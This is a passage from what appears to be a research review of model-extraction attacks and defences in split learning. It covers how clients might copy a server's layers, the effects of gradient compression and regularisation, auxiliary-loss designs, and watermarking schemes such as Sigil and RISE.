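Most work on compressing gradients in split learning aims to save bandwidth. One common method, top-*k* sparsification, sends only the *k* largest entries of a list. *Reducing Communication for Split Learning by Randomized Top-k Sparsification* (2023) describes a version that sometimes selects smaller entries too, which spreads training more evenly across the neurons. The client chooses which entries of the activation to send during the forward pass, and then needs gradients only for those entries.

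This choice of entries does not depend on the label, so a client that sends the same shortened activation with every label gets back the same entries of each gradient. Those entries determine *p* if at least *K* − 1 of them are independent, however many others the server leaves out.

The client learns less when the server returns fewer entries of each gradient. If the server in the worked example returned only the first entry, the client could calculate that *p*₂ = 0.3 and *p*₁ + *p*₃ = 0.7, but not the individual values of *p*₁ and *p*₃.

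A server would hide more by choosing different entries for each label, since the client could not match them across labels as easily. If the server chose entries at random each time, the client could recover the missing ones by repeating its queries. If it always sent the largest entries, repetition would not help, but the client would know that each missing entry was no larger than the smallest one it received. How well an attacker could use this information is an open question.

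For each training example, *SplitLite*, a system by Li, Tang and colleagues, compresses the change in the gradient since the server last sent one. It approximates the change with a low-rank matrix and then rounds the result. The rounding is random but unbiased (its average equals the unrounded value), so it does not systematically distort training.

Unbiased rounding also lets an attacker average the errors away by repeating a query. Repetition could help in another way, because the client and server both store their latest approximation of each gradient. If the server half is frozen and the client resends the same activation and label, the server would send a correction for whatever the previous approximation missed. Li, Tang and colleagues designed the system to reduce communication, not to hide the server's weights.

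### Defences tested against label theft

Experiments in vertical federated learning also suggest that altering the gradients does little against an attacker that relies on its own layers. Fu and colleagues tested adding noise to the gradients, compressing them, rounding them coarsely, and using a privacy method that shares only some of their values. None was effective against model completion, which retrains the missing layers much as Train-ME does.

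Later studies reached similar conclusions. *KDk* (2024) found that gradient compression preserved the model's accuracy best among the defences it compared with its own, but reduced the success of model completion only slightly. Stronger compression made both the model and the attack less accurate. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) tested a wide range of protections and found that they could stop most label-theft attacks, but model completion was hard to prevent.

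Model completion does not use the gradients directly after training, so noise during training can weaken it only by making the attacker's layers less useful, and the real model uses the same layers. Train-ME should be equally hard to stop by changing gradients. *LADSG* (2025) calls the attacker's two sources of information the "model path" and the "gradient path", and warns that an attacker who combines them can get around a defence that covers only one.

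Attacks that use gradients can survive a loss of precision. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) tested rounding gradients to 12 possible values and explained that an attacker could still use their signs, which the method keeps so that the model can learn. *LEA* (2026) tested noise and compression against an attack that identifies the right labels by comparing gradients. The correct candidate often remained the closest match even after these changes made it less similar, but very strong noise could make the attacker choose the wrong one.

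These attackers wanted labels, and inferring labels requires much less information than copying a deep server half. Coarse gradients might therefore stop extraction while still leaking labels. The results for model completion are more relevant because that attack produces a working classifier.

### Limiting what the client half learns

The defence that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, L1 regularisation, targets the client half rather than the gradients. It adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the client half's weights. This pushes many of the weights towards zero, so the client half extracts less information from each picture and gives an attacker a worse starting point.

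They tested three strengths of the penalty against Train-ME with 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy of the original model and the copy when the server held four or five layers.

| λ | Original, *N* = 4 | Copy, *N* = 4 | Original, *N* = 5 | Copy, *N* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.45% | 91.02% | 91.71% | 90.23% |
| 0.00005 | 90.66% | 89.44% | 90.43% | 87.45% |
| 0.0001 | 87.90% | 86.24% | 88.37% | 82.18% |
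| 0.0002 | 82.96% | 80.56% | 85.00% | 76.45% |

At *N* = 5, the strongest penalty reduced the copy's accuracy by almost 14 points and the original's by nearly 7, widening the gap between them from 1.5 points to 8.6. At *N* = 4, the same penalty reduced the original's accuracy by 8.5 points, almost as much as the copy's, which fell by 10.5.

The weakest penalty may be a better choice. At *N* = 5, it lowered the original's accuracy by 1.3 points and the copy's by 2.8. It also more than doubled the error when a curious server tried to reconstruct clients' pictures, from 0.0114 to 0.0270, which is above the minimum of 0.025 that *EMGAN* later used for a safe cut. Stronger penalties raised this error less, and the strongest raised it only to 0.0145.

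Even with the strongest penalty, the copy was far more accurate than a whole network trained from scratch on the same number of images. Li, Chen and colleagues rejected this defence in 2024 because it made the original model much less accurate, and argued that loss-based dispatching works better. However, dispatching works only against gradient queries, and they tested the penalty only against retraining.

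## What current split-training systems return, and what surveys record

In split training, the server has usually had to return gradients because the client's layers could not learn without them. Several recent designs avoid this by giving the client its own loss. The aim was to save bandwidth and memory, but the change also affects what a client can find out about the server's layers.

### Training the client half without returned gradients

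In auxiliary-loss training, the client attaches a small output network to the end of its own layers. Each step then runs as follows.

1. The client runs a batch through its layers and passes the activation to the auxiliary network, which predicts the labels.
2. The client computes a loss from those predictions, backpropagates through the auxiliary network and its own layers, and updates both.
3. It sends the activation and the labels to the server, which trains its own half on them and returns nothing.

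In *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss*, Zihad, Owino and colleagues (2026) used a single fully connected layer as the auxiliary network. They trained ResNet-110, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one, five and ten clients. Over 50 epochs, accuracy rose at about the same pace as in ordinary split learning and reached a similar level. Traffic fell by about half because only activations crossed the cut, and peak memory use fell by up to 58%. Most epochs took somewhat longer because the client had an extra layer to train.

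Mu and Shen (2025) show the drop in accuracy more clearly in *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency*. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with five clients for 200 epochs. The auxiliary network had about 23,000 parameters, compared with 961,000 in the server half.

| Server half | What the client half learns from | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Traffic |
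|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per client | Returned gradients | 80.55% | 61.17% | 172 GB |
| One copy per client | Auxiliary network | 77.75% | 54.67% | 87 GB |
| One shared copy | Returned gradients | 73.74% | 50.14% | 172 GB |
| One shared copy | Auxiliary network, with activations sent every fifth batch | 76.52% | 42.33% | 18 GB |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in what the client half learns from. Training without the server's gradients scored 2.8 percentage points lower when the clients had similar data and 6.5 points lower when they did not. On F-EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, training with the auxiliary network did slightly better than training with returned gradients, but the auxiliary network was almost half the size of the whole model.

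Uneven data may matter less than the table suggests. In *FSL-SAGE*, Nair, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the shared-copy version with a larger network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 83.74% to 80.40% when the clients' data were uneven. However, they stopped every method after the same amount of traffic, which favours methods that send less data.

A client that receives no gradients from the server cannot use Craft-ME, GAN-ME, GM-ME or EMGAN, or solve for the server's probabilities. It can still use Train-ME, which needs only the client half and some labelled images. Auxiliary-loss training might even make Train-ME easier. Zihad and colleagues train the client half so that a single layer can classify images from its output, and an attacker retraining the missing layers would want the same property.

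The client's own layers and the auxiliary network also form a complete classifier. In Mu and Shen's design, the server averages the clients' halves and auxiliary networks and sends both back. A free-rider with no data therefore receives a working classifier trained on everyone's data, without needing an attack, though it is probably less accurate than the full model. Zihad and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the client's own classifier, which would show an owner how much the server half adds.

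### Sending clients an approximation of the server half

When the client half trains on a purely local loss, its updates don't take the server's layers into account. Nair and colleagues' method, FSL-SAGE, addresses this by training each client's auxiliary network to approximate the gradients that the server would have returned. The client then uses these approximations to update its own layers. In the image experiments, each client sends activations and labels to the server every five steps, and the server sends back a newly fitted auxiliary network every ten rounds.

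To fit the network, the server takes the activations *A*ⱼ and labels *y*ⱼ that the client has sent and minimises

Σⱼ ‖*ĝ*(*A*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ) − *g*(*A*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ)‖²,

where *g* is the server's own gradient at the cut and *ĝ* is the auxiliary network's. GM-ME uses the same kind of loss, except that it compares gradients at the picture instead of at the cut. A GM-ME attacker has to collect the gradients and train the surrogate itself. In FSL-SAGE, the server does this work and sends the client the result.

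A limit on queries offers little protection here, because the client can compute unlimited gradients with the auxiliary network without contacting the server. The client also holds all the network's layers, so it can read the network's predictions. These may differ from the server's if the client sends each activation with only one label. But a dishonest client could send each activation with all ten labels, and the server would then fit the auxiliary network to all ten gradients. As with GM-ME, a network that closely matched those gradients would usually make nearly the same predictions as the server half.

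How much the approximation reveals also depends on its size. In the main image experiments, the auxiliary network had 2.1 million parameters and the server half had 10.5 million, so it could not be an exact copy. Nair and colleagues also tried other sizes, from a single layer of about 5 kilobytes to a network with the same architecture as the server half. With the largest network, the server would send each client a trained imitation of its entire half.

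In their theory, an auxiliary network that can closely imitate the server half gives a tighter bound on how well training converges. The bound includes the error of the best possible auxiliary network, which is zero if the network can reproduce the server half exactly. In practice, a small network can be enough. On CIFAR-10, larger auxiliary networks made the final model less accurate, possibly because they overfitted.

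However, fitting the auxiliary network to the server also improves accuracy less when that network is small. FSL-SAGE, the method of Nair and colleagues, reached 56.06% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with evenly divided data, compared with 50.94% for Mu and Shen's method, which does not do this fitting. In *Lean Clients, Full Accuracy*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a very small auxiliary network. They found no significant advantage for FSL-SAGE and attributed this to the network's size. The method therefore seems to help most when the auxiliary network is large, which is also when it could reveal the most about the server half.

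An owner could limit the exposure by having the server stop updating the auxiliary networks after a chosen round, which Nair and colleagues call the lazy version. The client's approximation then goes out of date as the server half keeps learning. They proposed this version to reduce traffic, and it loses some accuracy.

These four papers measure efficiency and accuracy, and none of their experiments includes a client that tries to copy the server half. Any judgment about the security of these designs is therefore an inference from how they work.

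### Fine-tuning split language models

Kou and colleagues' own method, HERON-SFL, also uses auxiliary networks. The client estimates how to change its weights by altering them slightly and measuring how its local loss changes, so it does not need backpropagation. To fine-tune GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 blocks of layers, they gave the client the first six blocks and an auxiliary network with three more. Because the auxiliary network had not been trained, they started it with weights copied from the first blocks of the server half.

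Kou and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so the client keeps exact copies of them. This does no harm with GPT-2, which anyone can download, but the owner of a private model would be giving away the original weights of three of the server's 18 blocks. They mention the risk to model privacy as a drawback of giving clients a full model.

Extracting the server's layers from gradients is mostly a concern for owners who keep the original model private. The survey of split fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues describes an attack that relies on a fine-tuned model staying close to the public model it started from. A curious server uses the public weights in place of the client's hidden layers when it tries to reconstruct the client's text. A curious client could likewise download the public version of the server's layers. The download is an exact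 copy if the server keeps those layers frozen, and if the server trains them, only the changes are secret.

Language models also make one of the earlier attacks harder. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so sending one activation with every possible label would take about 50,000 queries per predicted token, compared with ten for a CIFAR-10 image. The last hidden layer of GPT-2 Medium has only 1,024 numbers per token, too few for the linear equations described earlier to have a unique solution. An attacker would need more information about the final layer or a different method.

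The U-shaped configuration makes the server's layers easier to imitate, but there is a strong reason to use it. When a language model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a client that sends its labels is sending its text. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it essential to compute the loss on the client, although the U-shaped configuration doubles the traffic.

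### Watermarks as evidence after a theft

Sigil is a watermark that Dai and colleagues embed in the client half through returned gradients. It uses a secret random matrix and a secret string of bits, 50 by default. The server multiplies each activation it receives by the matrix to get one number per bit. It then adds a small gradient to the one it returns, which pushes each number to be positive if its bit is 1 and negative if its bit is 0.

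The server limits this extra gradient to a fraction of the ordinary gradient's length. With a limit of 1%, at least 99% of the bits matched by the end of training, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. To check a suspect model, the owner runs random inputs through its first layers and counts the matching bits. An unmarked model should match about half by chance, and Dai and colleagues treat more than 70% as proof of ownership.

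The mark does not prevent imitation of the server half, but it might help afterwards. The thief needs the client half to use the copy, and if the thief leaves that half unchanged, the stolen model carries the mark. The mark would show where the first layers came from, but not that anyone had imitated the rest. The owner would also need to see the activations at the cut, which a thief who sells only predictions would not reveal.

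Dai and colleagues note that a thief can defeat Sigil's mark by reordering the neurons at the cut, without affecting the model's accuracy. Someone who steals existing weights has to reorder the next layer to match, but an attacker training a new server half can reorder the neurons first and train the new layers on the reordered activations.

Sigil also needs the server to return gradients. A server that switched to auxiliary-loss training would remove one way to copy its layers, but it could no longer use Sigil to mark the client half.

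RISE, by Tang and colleagues, combines the signature in the server's weights, described earlier, with marks added by the clients. Each client adds a secret trigger pattern to some of its training pictures and gives those pictures a wrong label. The finished model tends to predict that label whenever the trigger appears, so a client can check a suspect model from its predictions alone. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues detected the clients' marks about 94% of the time and the server's signature every time.

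An imitation of the server half is unlikely to carry the server's signature. The clients' triggers, however, affect both halves, so a model that reuses the client half might still partly respond to them. Tang and colleagues did not test this on a model with retrained server layers. A client's trigger also proves only that the client took part in training, which a client that later stole the model could prove too.

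RISE could also identify free-riders. The server asks each client to demonstrate its trigger, and a client that contributed no training has none to show. In Tang and colleagues' test, a passive free-rider almost never succeeded, and one that tried to forge a trigger succeeded 18.53% of the time. This check might discourage the attackers who benefit most from gradients, but an EMGAN attacker sends the server generated pictures throughout training and could add a trigger to some of them.

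### What surveys cover

Surveys of split learning cover attacks on private data much more than theft of the server's layers. Liu and colleagues compare their 2026 survey with nine earlier ones and list five of those as covering privacy. They describe one of the 2025 surveys as an evaluation of defences against data reconstruction and label inference.

Their own review of attacks has seven headings. Five of them concern private information:

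- reconstructing inputs from activations
- reconstructing labels from gradients
- combining activations and gradients to recover text
- finding out whether a particular record was in the training data
- inferring sensitive properties, such as an author's identity

The other two are data poisoning and backdoors, in which a participant corrupts the model. None of the headings covers a client that copies the server's layers. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' table of attacks that reconstruct inputs from activations lists 12 methods, all for use by a server.

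The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the reverse form of model theft, in which the server imitates the client's half using *PCAT* or a method called UnSplit. It also describes model completion, which is very similar to Train-ME, as a way to infer private labels. A server operator could therefore read about the main technique in the survey without learning that clients can use it to replace the server's half.

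Oksuz and colleagues' review of extraction through explanations also leaves out this kind of theft. The emphasis on clients' data is understandable, since protecting that data is the main reason for using split learning. But the number of papers on each attack reflects what interests researchers, not how likely or harmful the attack is.

### Deployments and reported thefts

Li, Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had put split federated learning into practice, and the newer papers give little reason to think that this has changed. Nair and colleagues and Dai and colleagues each ran their experiments on a single graphics card, with simulated clients. Liu and colleagues describe in their introduction how small companies could use split learning to fine-tune language models, but do not name one that does.

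However, research papers are a poor record of commercial practice. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers doesn't need to publish its training protocol and may not call the method split learning.

At least one public system returns gradients through layers that its users do not run. Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2023), which Liu and colleagues cite, spreads the layers of a large language model across volunteers' computers. A user can fine-tune small additions to the model by sending activations through these layers and receiving gradients in return. The layers stay frozen, so the gradients are consistent, which makes extraction easier. But the models are openly available, so a user has no reason to extract them.

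Dai and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both give theft as the reason for their watermarks, but neither paper describes a real case of a client stealing part of a split model. The absence of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because if few organisations use split training with valuable private models, few clients may have had the chance to steal one.

A theft would also be hard to notice, whether the client used gradient queries or retrained the missing layers offline. The thief could use the copy privately or offer only its predictions, so the owner would have no weights to inspect. An owner who discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.
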